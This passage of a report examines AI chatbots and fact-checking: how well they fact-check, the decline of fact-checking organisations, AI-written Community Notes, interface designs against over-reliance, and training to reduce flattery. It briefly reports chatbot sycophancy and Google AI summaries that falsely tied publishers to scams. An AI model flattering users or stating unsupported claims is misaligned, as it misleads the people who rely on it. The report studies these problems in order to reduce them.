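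| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline did about as much harm as a right verdict did good. In the first experiment, excluding verdicts of "unverifiable", the chatbot had to be right about 51% of the time on true headlines and about 37% of the time on false ones to do more good than harm. ChatGPT 3.5 was right in three of its seven definite verdicts on true headlines (43%), while GPT-5.1 was far above the 51% threshold. This calculation assumes that people would react to each kind of verdict in the same way if the chatbot were less accurate.

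Accuracy can't account for the whole difference, because ChatGPT 3.5 was very good at identifying false headlines and still did not significantly reduce belief in them. The form of the fact-check may also matter. DeVerna and colleagues showed everyone the same text, while He and colleagues let people ask their own questions and see the sources. But He and colleagues had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot. Some participants may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it.

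### Why reactions to Grok split by party

Renault and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them. Knowing that a fact-check came from Perplexity caused no such split.

A chatbot's political slant does not always divide people in this way. In one study, He and colleagues built a chatbot that drew on left-leaning outlets and another that drew on right-leaning ones, and instructed each to reflect the politics of its sources. Most participants noticed the slant, but it made no detectable difference to how much a correct verdict reduced their trust in false headlines. It made only a small difference to how much a correct verdict affected their trust in true ones.

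One possible explanation is that these chatbots had no reputation. Grok's owner has well-known political views, so people may decide how much to trust it before they read its answer. An experiment with 2,144 Americans supports this (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*). Each participant talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, and a short message describing ChatGPT as biased against their side made it less persuasive. Politicians who attack a chatbot as biased could therefore weaken its corrections, even if the accusation is unfair.

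People can also choose a fact-checker that matches their politics. When He and colleagues offered a choice, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Users of Grok and Perplexity appear to divide by party in a similar way. If a Republican asks Grok about a post and a Democrat asks Perplexity, each may get a verdict from a source they trust. Judging by the posts that both bots rated, those verdicts would directly contradict each other about one time in seven.

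## Whether AI is weakening fact-checking organisations and volunteers

Chatbots often debunk a false claim by repeating what a fact-checker has already published, so their accuracy depends partly on people continuing to check facts. Fewer organisations do this now than two years ago, and new Community Notes volunteers are less likely to stay than they used to be. AI use grew over the same period, but fact-checkers also lost much of their funding.

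### Fewer projects and narrower coverage

The Reporters' Lab at Duke University in the United States has tracked the world's fact-checking projects since 2014. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, reports a record 464 active projects in 2024 and 437 on 1 June 2026. In 2025, 10 projects opened and more than 30 stopped publishing. The total is about 6% below its peak but still more than double the roughly 180 projects of 2016.

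The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* gives a better idea of how much checking gets done than a census of projects, which counts a lone journalist and a newsroom of 30 as one project each. The network, which sets professional standards for fact-checkers, surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries in February 2026. Of these, 67.2% called themselves financially vulnerable and another 8.8% said they were in financial crisis.

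| Share of surveyed fact-checking organisations | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut full-time staff | 14.9% | 38.3% |
| Added full-time staff | 42.6% | 23.4% |
| Checked claims about public health | 95.6% | 86.1% |
| Checked claims about climate science | 75.2% | 55.5% |
| Checked historical claims | 59.9% | 40.1% |
| Faced legal action over their journalism | 16.4% | 20.4% |

Fewer organisations covered each topic in the survey than a year earlier. The network doesn't know whether they were doing less work overall or deliberately narrowing their focus. The survey also leaves out what the closed projects used to check, because only surviving organisations could answer.

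Yet 62% of the organisations said their audience had grown, and only 13.9% said it had shrunk. The organisations estimated these changes themselves, and much of the growth may have come from video. Short-form video was named by 72.3% as the best way to reach new audiences, while written fact-checks declined. An organisation can therefore gain viewers on TikTok while losing readers on its own website.

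### Platforms, aid and politics

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, pays fact-checkers in many countries to assess posts. In January 2025 it announced that it would end this programme in the United States and use volunteer notes like X's instead. Many of the programmes it supports elsewhere are still running. According to a survey by the International Fact-Checking Network, Meta's average share of fact-checkers' revenue fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025, and TikTok's fell from 11.9% to 5.1%. These averages are rough, and they can't all cover the same organisations, because the survey's averages for 11 revenue sources add up to about 128%.

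The end of USAID, the American government's aid agency, also reduced media funding, particularly in Eastern Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America. In the survey, 29.2% of organisations reported pressure, restrictions or interference from government authorities in 2025.

Ryan does not attribute any closure to AI, and some losses have other known causes. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, stopped publishing after it lost its revenue from Meta and TikTok. *The Washington Post* abandoned its Fact Checker column after its longtime author, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout.

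The timing also suggests that AI is not the main cause. The number of projects grew steadily until 2022, when growth slowed sharply, and barely changed in 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of 2022, so something else must have slowed the growth first.

Lost contracts with platforms can't explain every fall in revenue either. Only 18.2% of organisations said they had lost an agreement with a technology company in 2025, while 45.3% said their revenue had fallen. Even if every organisation that lost an agreement also lost revenue as a result, another 27% must have lost revenue for some other reason. They may have lost grants, or received less money under agreements that survived. AI may also have played a part, but the survey had no question about why revenue had fallen.

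### Search summaries and lost visits

Angie Drobnic Holan, the network's director, said in a speech that "AI-generated summaries and monopolistic platforms" had undercut fact-checkers' business models (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*). People who searched for a rumour used to have to open a fact-checker's article to read the verdict, and might then see an advertisement or make a donation. If the search page gives the verdict, they may never visit the site.

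It is unclear how many visits fact-checkers have lost in this way. Most people in the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey did not consistently click through from AI answers to the sources, but people did not open every link on an ordinary search results page either. The fact-checkers' survey asked about total audience, not visits from search engines.

Judging by the revenue figures, the direct loss appears modest for most organisations. On average, advertising provided about 6% of revenue, and donations and memberships about 5%. If summaries had halved both, the average organisation would have lost between 5% and 6% of its income. By comparison, the average share of revenue that came from Meta fell by 11 percentage points in a year. An organisation that depends on advertising would lose much more.

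The indirect loss could be larger. For-profit media outlets make up 34.8% of the organisations surveyed, and some belong to larger news companies. A newspaper that loses visitors from search may close its fact-checking desk to save money, and the closure would look like an ordinary newsroom cut. Foundations may also be less willing to renew a grant if fewer people read the fact-checks.

A reader who gets the correct verdict from a summary is not harmed at first, but is harmed later if the organisation that did the research can't afford to investigate the next rumour.

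### More fakes to check, and little payment from AI companies

AI also makes fact-checkers' work harder. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 49.6% of organisations called deepfakes and other synthetic media a major challenge, and 42.3% called them a moderate one. To debunk a fake video, a fact-checker may have to find the original footage or show that the event never happened.

Fakes that take longer to check could reduce coverage even at an organisation that has lost no money. For example, a team with 200 working hours a week can complete 20 checks if they take 10 hours on average, but only 16 if fakes raise the average to 12.5 hours. The survey did not measure how long checks take, so it is unknown how much of the narrower coverage is due to longer checks. When organisations chose their biggest challenges from a list that did not include synthetic media, 89.1% picked funding,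 almost the same share as in 2024.

AI companies pay very few fact-checkers for their work. About four of the 137 organisations that answered (2.9%) said they had made an agreement with an AI company in 2025, down from 5% in the previous survey. Most leave their websites open to AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, while 14.6% block them and 22.6% don't know whether they do.

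Unlike the loss of Meta's money, the lack of payment from AI companies does not reduce most fact-checkers' income, because they never had any from those companies. It does mean that a new group of users benefits from their work without helping to fund it. Blocking crawlers might give fact-checkers some bargaining power, but it could also leave chatbots with few sources except those repeating the rumour.

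Peter Erdelyi, a media executive who spoke at the same conference as Holan, suggested that fact-checkers find other customers. They could monitor misinformation for insurers, write guides for pharmacists or train staff at clinics. That might keep an organisation open, though its staff would spend more time on claims that matter to those customers.

### Whether Grok drew volunteers away

On X, Grok could replace unpaid fact-checkers more directly, because a user who doubts a post can ask it for a quick answer instead of requesting a Community Note and waiting for volunteers. Renault and colleagues observed that volunteers proposed substantially fewer notes after Grok's account began answering users in March 2025. They suggested that chatbots may substitute for Community Notes, but said their paper offered no evidence that Grok had caused the fall. Glauser (2026) also reports that the two coincided,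 in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*

In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou tried to estimate what would have happened without Grok by projecting the trend from the three months before its launch over the three months after. Requests for notes, active contributors, notes written and ratings all fell significantly below the projection.

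The weakness of this method is that the effects of anything else that changed around the same time also count as effects of Grok. Suppose that, as a political controversy builds, volunteers write 90, 95 and then 100 notes a day in the three months before a chatbot's launch. Interest then fades, and they write 98, 96 and 94 a day in the three months after it. A straight line through the first three months predicts 105, 110 and 115, so the volunteers appear to have written 13% fewer notes than expected, even if nobody used the chatbot. A longer run of earlier data would make this mistake less likely.

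Community Notes was already in trouble. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, tracked how many new authors were still writing notes a year later:

| First note written in | Still writing a year later |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 46% |
| Second half of 2023 | 40% |
| First half of 2024 | 34% |
| Second half of 2024 | 31% |

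The drop from 46% to 40% came entirely before Grok's launch, and the later drops were no larger. The share of notes that raters found helpful enough to display had also been falling since May 2024. If Grok drew volunteers away, it added to a decline that had already begun.

Evidence from individual posts also gives little support to the idea that Grok replaces notes. Bobek and colleagues studied 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about. If Grok's answers made notes seem unnecessary, posts with more questions to Grok should have received fewer requests for notes. After allowing for likes, replies and other measures of attention, the researchers found no significant link between the number of questions and either requests for notes or helpful notes. But comparing posts would not detect volunteers giving up on Community Notes altogether, because that would reduce the number of notes on all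 of them.

Grok also answers many questions that volunteers would probably never have dealt with. In Wack and Warren's sample from early 2026, 84.4% of the posts that people asked Grok about had no Community Note of any kind, and only 3.3% had a visible one.

Some of this gap comes from X's rules, which allow a note to appear publicly only if it calls the post misleading. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming that posts in the sample were accurate, and X displayed none of them. Grok may therefore be the only one of the two systems that can confirm a true post for a user who doubts it.

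### Notes written by AI

AI now also writes Community Notes. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run programs that propose notes, though human volunteers' ratings still determine which ones appear. According to Indicator, AI wrote an average of 11% of notes rated helpful in December 2025 and about 18% in early January 2026. A later Indicator article reports that by May, about half of the notes visible to users came from only eight AI writers.

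Much of this output comes from X itself. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe a program, built by X's Community Notes team, that wrote 52% of the notes rated helpful in June 2026. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) reports that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the system.

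X's program works through a queue of posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok whether a post is true. One model estimates which posts could earn a helpful note. Two versions of Grok then research and draft notes, and filters discard the weak ones. After submitting a note, the program tracks its ratings and deletes it if it looks likely to fail. A person who asks Grok about a post instead of requesting a note may therefore still prompt one.

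Miller and colleagues say that AI writing adds to what people write. Their best evidence is that the daily number of helpful notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. They also point out that among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% only from people.

But their figures suggest that people now write fewer of the notes that appear. For every 100 helpful notes a day before AI writers arrived, there were 186 a year later. If X's program still wrote 52% of them, as it had in June, it accounted for about 97, leaving about 89 for human volunteers and other AI writers combined. Human output would have fallen by at least 11%, although the earlier loss of volunteers could explain some or all of that.

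The 42% is also ambiguous because some posts with only AI notes would have received a human note anyway. X's program was the first to propose a note on 60% of the posts where it competed with another writer, and a volunteer who finds a good draft has little reason to write another.

AI writers could also discourage volunteers by filling the queue of notes awaiting ratings, since they can write notes but not rate them. In October 2025, Indicator warned that they might worsen the backlog and leave more human notes unpublished. X limits this by basing each AI writer's daily quota on a score, which is the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500.

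So far, X's program seems to use volunteers' time efficiently. It produced 52% of helpful notes from 22% of all ratings, so it needed about a quarter as many ratings per helpful note as everyone else.

It is less clear whether seeing their notes published keeps volunteers writing. Indicator's October 2025 article reported that volunteers whose first note appeared publicly were 5% more likely to write another. After adding data up to June 2026, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues say it is unclear whether there is any positive effect.

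Raters seem to find AI notes about as good as human ones. Columbia Journalism Review reports that they rated both helpful equally often, though some AI writers did much better than others. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared AI and human notes on the same posts in a field test. According to Miller and colleagues, the AI writer in that test was slower than people, but its notes got better ratings than the average human note once the researchers adjusted for how many raters had seen each one.

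Having more people or AI programs write notes doesn't help when raters can't agree on them. DiResta describes a false claim that officials had rigged the ballot count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. Fact-checkers debunked it quickly, and both people and AI programs proposed notes, but no note got enough support across political lines to appear.

AI writers also need someone else to establish the facts. DiResta's bot often can't read state and local government websites because many of them block automated visitors. Election officials may also post explanations on Facebook, which the bot may not be able to read. It then has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information. If fewer journalists and fact-checkers publish such information, AI writers will have less to cite.

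Links in Community Notes don't fully show how much the notes depend on fact-checkers. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites a study in which only 1.2% of links went to fact-checking sites, while 55% went to news websites. But some of those news stories may rely on fact-checkers' work. Miller and colleagues cite research in which notes about previously documented misinformation were twice as likely as other notes to link to a fact-checker.

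### What fact-checkers gain from AI

Fact-checking organisations also use AI. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 53.3% had made AI tools part of their regular work and another 27.7% had tested them. The share using no AI fell from 20% to 5.1% in a year. Research was the most common use, at 77.4%, followed by translation, at 55.5%.

AI translation may already be helping fact-checking organisations reach more people. The share that at least occasionally publish in more than one language rose from 52.5% to 60.6%. The survey can't show that AI caused the increase, and 36.5% of organisations complained that AI tools work poorly in languages other than English.

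The survey did not measure whether AI made fact-checking faster or allowed organisations to check more claims. Although 78.1% of respondents said their methods had improved over the year, they were not asked how much of this came from AI. Coverage narrowed in the same year AI use spread, so any time saved did not make up for the cuts, though coverage might have narrowed more without AI.

Among fact-checkers asked about the next three years, 73% expected AI to play a supporting role in their work. Only 5.8% expected it to take the lead, down from 12.9% a year earlier.

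### How to separate the causes

Current evidence doesn't support blaming AI for most of the decline in professional fact-checking. AI has added to the workload and probably drawn visitors away from some organisations, but platforms and other funders caused most of the losses whose cause is known. On X, AI has clearly changed who writes Community Notes, but it's unclear how many volunteers it has driven away.

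The effect of AI search summaries would be the easiest to measure. Fact-checkers could pool their monthly figures for visits from search engines and compare languages or countries that got the summaries at different times. If visits fell soon after each launch, but not in languages or countries still without summaries, the summaries would be the likely cause. To find out whether lost visits lead to closures, the Duke Reporters' Lab could ask projects that shut down which sources of income they had lost, and when.

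X could test how AI-written notes affect volunteers by barring AI writers, for a month, from a random tenth of the posts that users had questioned. If volunteers wrote more notes per post on those posts than on the others, AI would be displacing some of their work. The experiment would not measure the effect on volunteers who had already left.

The effect of Grok's answers is harder to isolate, because X gave everyone access at about the same time. However, Wack and Warren mention that X now limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers when demand is high. Researchers could check whether non-subscribers request more notes at those times. They would need X's records of when the limits applied, and would have to account for news events that increase requests to both Grok and the volunteers.

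## Interfaces and models designed to keep users thinking

As fact-checking organisations cut staff and cover fewer topics, people who use AI have to catch more of its errors themselves. Designers have tried to help by slowing users down, making answers easier to check, and training chatbots to flatter less. In most experiments so far, such features made people rely less on AI in general, but they less often helped people tell its good advice from bad.

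### A pause before the answer

A cognitive forcing function is an interface feature that makes users think before they can accept an AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" prompt doctors to reconsider their first conclusion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice before ChatGPT existed. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested a swap, but it overlooked the right ingredient on a quarter of the questions.

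Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion. These three forcing designs did about equally well, so the table combines them. It shows which ingredient people chose to remove when the AI was wrong.

| Choice when the AI was wrong | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
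|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| The AI's wrong ingredient | No AI to follow | 64% | 48% |
| Another wrong ingredient | 51% | 27% | 26% |

Designs that forced people to think recovered a little under half of the accuracy they had lost to the AI's bad advice. But across all questions, including those the AI got right, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with these designs and 56% without them. They must therefore have been a few percentage points less accurate when the AI was right, probably because they rejected some good suggestions.

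The evidence that users dislike forcing functions is weaker than later papers tend to imply. Participants rated these designs as more complex but not more mentally demanding. They also liked them slightly less (3.62 out of 5, against 3.78), but the difference could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues base the trade-off mainly on the finding that people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system less. This may be partly because some of them noticed that the AI was often wrong.

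People with a high need for cognition benefited clearly more than the rest only on the harder part of the task. When people had to pick just the ingredient to remove, forcing raised accuracy when the AI was wrong from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. When they also had to find the best replacement, accuracy rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second, though the second group's gain could be due to chance. A pause may be enough to help people with a simple choice, but success on a harder one may still depend on how much effort they want to make.

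### Questioning an AI's plan

Many AI tools now show users a plan before or along with a long piece of work. An AI asked to report on the 20 mph limit might plan to compare road deaths in the limit's first year with deaths in the year before. A user who asks what that step assumes may realise that the comparison works only if the earlier year was typical.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts of this kind with 214 people. Each participant reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their final view, one group had to pick a step and identify what the AI had assumed. A second group had to name the most critical step and work out what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and the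 rest just clicked "Proceed".

People prompted to examine assumptions missed the fewest planted errors and reported no extra mental load. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that this prompt worked best, but their results only partly support that. The group did significantly better than people who answered the what-if question, but not significantly better than those who just clicked "Proceed".

A second analysis, which allowed for differences between tasks and between participants, found the opposite. The odds of judging a plan correctly were 55% lower with the assumptions prompt than with no prompt. With that reduction, someone who would otherwise be right 60% of the time would be right about 40% of the time. Because the two analyses conflict, the experiment is weak evidence that the prompt helps. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, although those who answered it missed the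 most errors.

### When an explanation is worth checking

In most experiments, explanations have not reduced over-reliance, even though a reader who sees the reasoning could spot the mistake. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves and the risk of accepting the answer. If following the explanation takes as much work as the task, it gives them no new reason to check.

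Suppose the resident asks a chatbot for the average number of road deaths over five years. The figure is in a council report that takes 30 minutes to read. The chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, and a wrong figure would cause 50 minutes of trouble later, so accepting it unchecked loses five minutes on average. A general account of how the chatbot found the figure doesn't help, because the resident would still have to read the report to check it. A page number cuts the check to one minute, which makes checking worthwhile.

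| What the chatbot provides | Accept unchecked | Check the explanation | Read the report | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general explanation, wrong 10% of the time | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | Accept |
| A page number, wrong 10% of the time | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 30 minutes | Check |
| A page number, wrong 1% of the time | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 30 minutes | Accept |

If a check takes c minutes, the task takes t, the chatbot is wrong with probability e and an error costs L minutes, checking is the cheapest choice when

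c < t and c < e × L

This assumes that a check always finds the error and that people know e and L, but they usually have only a vague idea of either.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people followed wrong advice as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance, and simpler explanations reduced it more. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced it. People put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand or that came with a hard maze.

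Mazes are an unusually good case for this argument because anyone can see whether a marked path runs through a wall, whereas a chatbot's explanation is usually more prose to check. In one small study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants considered ChatGPT's explanations important for judging its answers, yet in 9 of 13 cases where it was wrong they ended up agreeing with it. Asking it follow-up questions rarely led them to change their answers. Broken links and disreputable sources, which take only seconds to notice, did lower some participants' confidence.

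Some people will not look at an explanation, however good it is. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical prediction tool that showed doctors a gallery of similar patients. The people who helped build the tool loved the gallery, but the wider audience never used it. Marai and colleagues compare this with their own lack of interest in how a spam filter works.

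### Marking the doubtful parts

A chatbot could also point out the parts of an answer that most need checking. One method is to colour the pieces of text that the model gave a low probability as it wrote them.

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of colour-coding AI answers by the probability the model gave them. In the test, 120 people used a search tool built on GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. On the last pair of cars, the first search often returned a wrong measurement that the model had given a low probability. With plain text, 26% of people chose the right car, compared with 53% when low-probability measurements appeared in red and 58% when the other measurements also appeared in green.

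The colour highlighting worked by making people search again. Among people who asked for the whole comparison at once, 15 of 31 with highlighting ran a useful second search on the last pair, where the answer was wrong, compared with 2 of 19 without it. On the previous pair, where the answer was right, only 5 of 24 people with highlighting searched again, so it caused few needless checks. Users rated the highlighted versions slightly lower, but the differences could be due to chance.

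However, Spatharioti and colleagues had set up the tool so that this signal would be reliable. They gave it the correct measurements for every search except the first one on the last pair, so a second search corrected the error. An ordinary model can give a high probability to a popular misconception and a low one to a correct but unusual word.

Highlighting unlikely words did less in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from a law-school entrance test and guessed how many beans or sweets were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it deliberately bad, and answered again. Highlighting coloured a word pink if the model had given it a probability below about 61%, and a stronger red below about 37%, but an unlikely word in the middle of an argument is a poor clue to whether the conclusion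 is wrong. With highlighting, people became less willing to follow bad advice on the logic questions, but no better overall at telling it from good advice, and they thought less of the advice.

Bo and colleagues separate caution from judgement by dividing the share of good advice that people follow by the share of bad advice that they follow. Suppose people follow 80% of good advice and 60% of bad advice, a ratio of 1.33. If a new feature cuts these shares to 60% and 45%, people accept fewer errors because they have become more suspicious of all advice, and the ratio stays at 1.33.

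### Warnings on every answer

In Bo and colleagues' experiment, a sentence after each piece of advice reminding people to verify it significantly raised this ratio on the logic questions but not on the jars. It was the simplest feature tested, and no other feature raised the ratio significantly.

A warning that accompanies every answer can't show which answers are wrong. It can only prompt people to read more carefully, and that effect may wear off. Participants saw the reminder four times, while a regular chatbot user may see such a reminder thousands of times a year. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring it, as hospital staff do with frequent false alarms. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises a similar concern about companies that attach one standard disclaimer to many kinds of answer.

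The wording of warnings may also matter. In a survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), respondents gave low ratings to phrases such as "AI can make mistakes", which most already knew. They preferred direct instructions such as "double-check for accuracy". The survey measured preferences, and the wording people prefer may not be what makes them check.

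### Google's defence in Munich

A court case has also raised the question of whether users' general awareness of AI errors is enough. Two publishing companies in Munich took Google to court over AI summaries that appeared when someone searched for one of their brands with the German word for "scam". Google's search box suggested this combination. The summaries began with "Yes" and associated the companies with subscription traps run by unrelated firms, a connection that none of the linked pages made.

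On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I rejected Google's defence that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. In the judgment, published in Bavaria's legal database Gesetze Bayern (2026), the court said Google may well be right about what users know, but held that a false statement does not become acceptable because readers could disprove it with further research. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper front pages, since many people read only the headline. The summary was self-contained and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The judges added that if everyone had to treat the summaries as unreliable and check each link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

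The decision is an interim injunction (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*), and Google told reporters that it would appeal (Connor, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, 2026). Four days later, a Berlin court took a different view in a trademark and competition case, holding that users understand AI summaries as digests of other people's websites, according to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026).

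The Munich ruling protects the companies that a false answer describes, but does not directly help the users who believe it. It gives Google a reason to check its summaries against the pages they cite, which would remove some errors before anyone has to notice them. A company could also respond by adding a more prominent warning, since the judges mentioned the lack of one, but they did not have to decide whether a warning would have been enough.

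### Chatbots that give hints

Tutor and study modes hold back the answer. ChatGPT's study mode and Gemini's Guided Learning, both introduced in 2025, ask students what they already know, break a problem into steps and offer hints. Students can switch back to the ordinary chatbot at any time, including when a problem gets hard and a hint would teach them most.

Results from trials in which students had no choice may not carry over to study modes that students can turn off. In the Turkish school trial by Bastani and colleagues, a tutor that gave only hints avoided the harm done by a plain chatbot but did not raise later test scores. Even if a study mode raised a student's scores by 0.2 standard deviations, the average for a class in which one student in five kept it on would rise by only 0.04. The companies that offer these modes have usage records that would show how many students keep them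 on. They could also turn the mode on by default for a random half of new student accounts and compare how long each group kept using it.

Bo and colleagues tested a version of this for adults. Their chatbot argued for an answer without stating it, or left out the last step of a calculation. People became better at resisting bad advice on both tasks but needed significantly more time. On the jar questions, some also stopped using good advice.

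Teachers can build hints into a course instead. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (Zahra, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a semester-long statistics course at an American university in which ChatGPT was instructed to ask Socratic questions. Students had to think about a problem on their own, then discuss it with ChatGPT, then report how their thinking had changed. They earned marks for how well they used ChatGPT. By the end, the 14 students knew more statistics and rated their own AI skills higher, but their scores on a standard test of critical thinking had not changed. The study had no comparison group, so the gain in statistics may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT. With only 14 students, the study could also have missed a modest change in critical thinking.

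The students did not always use ChatGPT as their teachers had hoped. *Three Pathways of Student-AI Interaction* (Zahra, 2026) classified 50 of the 580 messages sent in what appears to be the same course. It labelled 46% of them passive review and 18% simple questions. In the other 36%, students tested their reasoning against the AI's. These figures probably make the students look more passive than they were. When Zahra had GPT-5 sort the same messages, it put 28% of them in a new category for students who had done a calculation themselves and wanted to know if it was right.

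### Training a model to agree less

Besides changing the interface, developers can change the model so that its answers are different. Sycophancy comes partly from raters who prefer agreeable replies, so one remedy is to change what raters reward. In the earlier example with β at 0.1, a 55% preference for the agreeable reply produced a chatbot that agreed 88% of the time. If new instructions to raters lowered that preference to 50%, the chatbot would agree half the time, as it did before training, and at 45% the same formula implies it would agree only 12% of the time.

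A small change in ratings can therefore produce a chatbot that disagrees out of habit, which is as uninformative as one that always agrees. Consistency is a better target. A developer can put the same question to the model twice, once as a supporter of the speed limit and once as an opponent, and reward replies that reach the same conclusion. This works even if the developer doesn't know the right answer, although a model can be consistently wrong. The developer should compare the facts in the replies as well as their tone, because in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues one-sided facts did more than praise to make attitudes extreme.

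A chatbot can bring people with opposite leanings closer together without being designed to oppose them. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment did this even though it was sycophantic, partly because it also raised counter-arguments. Developers may therefore do more good by including some counter-arguments in every answer than by adding a separate "challenge me" setting, which would mostly attract people who already like to test their views.

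### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Whether a model admits ignorance also depends on what its developers reward. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can only help. If a wrong answer loses k points, a model that is right with probability p gains from answering only when

p > k / (1 + k)

Answering makes sense when the chance of being right is above 50% if k is 1, as in the rule Marcoccia and colleagues used when they paid people, and only above 75% if k is 3. Such scoring works well only if the model can estimate that chance, and the models in the 2024 study mentioned earlier were poor at this.

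A chatbot that declines to answer some questions will also withhold some correct answers. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right. After retraining, it declines 25 of them, including 15 it would have got wrong and 10 it would have got right. Users now receive 5 wrong answers instead of 20. If they accept 80% of the wrong answers, as in Shaw and Nave's first study, they believe 4 errors instead of 16, but they also miss 10 correct answers. Avoiding the errors is worth losing those answers if the questions are about medicines, but not if they are about film trivia.

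### Why users reward the effortless version

Each of these measures requires time, effort or patience from users, who can easily move to a chatbot without it. In another experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, 90 people compared cars using either AI search or ordinary search. The AI search group finished in about half the time and rated the experience 4.41 out of 5, against 3.10 for ordinary search. On a comparison that the AI tended to get wrong, only 47% of the AI search group chose the right car, compared with 93% of the ordinary search group. Yet both groups considered their results equally reliable. A company therefore loses users if it adds a noticeable delay, and gains little from the improved accuracy because users can't see it.

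Forcing designs would waste less time if they slowed people down only on the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose someone asks 20 questions a week and gets one wrong answer. A 30-second wait before every answer would add up to ten minutes a week. If it cut the chance of following the wrong answer from 64% to 48%, as the forcing designs did in a study by Buçinca and colleagues, it would prevent one mistake about every six weeks, or roughly one for each hour of waiting. If the chatbot could pick out a quarter of its answers that contained three-quarters of its errors, waiting only on those would take about 20 minutes for each mistake prevented. Making checks quicker could help even more, since a link to the exact passage in a source saves time for anyone who wanted to check anyway.

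Companies could also change how they measure success. Liu and colleagues want developers to train models partly for users' long-term abilities, and asking users to rate answers later would be a simple step towards that. A tenant who gives a wrong figure a thumbs-up today might give it a thumbs-down next week, after the landlord has objected. Later ratings would catch only the mistakes that users discover, and they would not make a slower chatbot more popular in the meantime.

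Schools and employers are better placed to demand such features, because they choose the tool and are also harmed by poor learning or bad work. For everyone else, independent testers could publish how often ordinary users of each chatbot believe its errors. A company that slowed its users down for good reason would then have a published figure to show that it helped.

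## Teaching people to check AI output

A pupil can turn off a study mode or switch to another chatbot, but the habit of checking works with any chatbot. Courses that try to build this habit teach people to investigate sources, recognise manipulation or understand how chatbots go wrong. A good course makes people reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

### Leaving the page

When professional fact-checkers land on an unfamiliar website, they open a new tab before reading it closely, search for the site or its author, and see what others say about who runs it and why. Then they decide whether to go back and read the page or look for a better source. This practice, called lateral reading, suits the internet because people can easily make their own page look respectable but can rarely control what others write about it.

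Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues tested the method in an American school district in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2021). Teachers gave 271 students six one-hour lessons over three months, while 228 others had their regular classes. The taught students improved significantly more at judging online material. Education Week (2023) reported, apparently about the same trial, that they nearly doubled their ability to make "wise choices". They may still have made many poor choices, since going from two right answers in ten to four is also a doubling.

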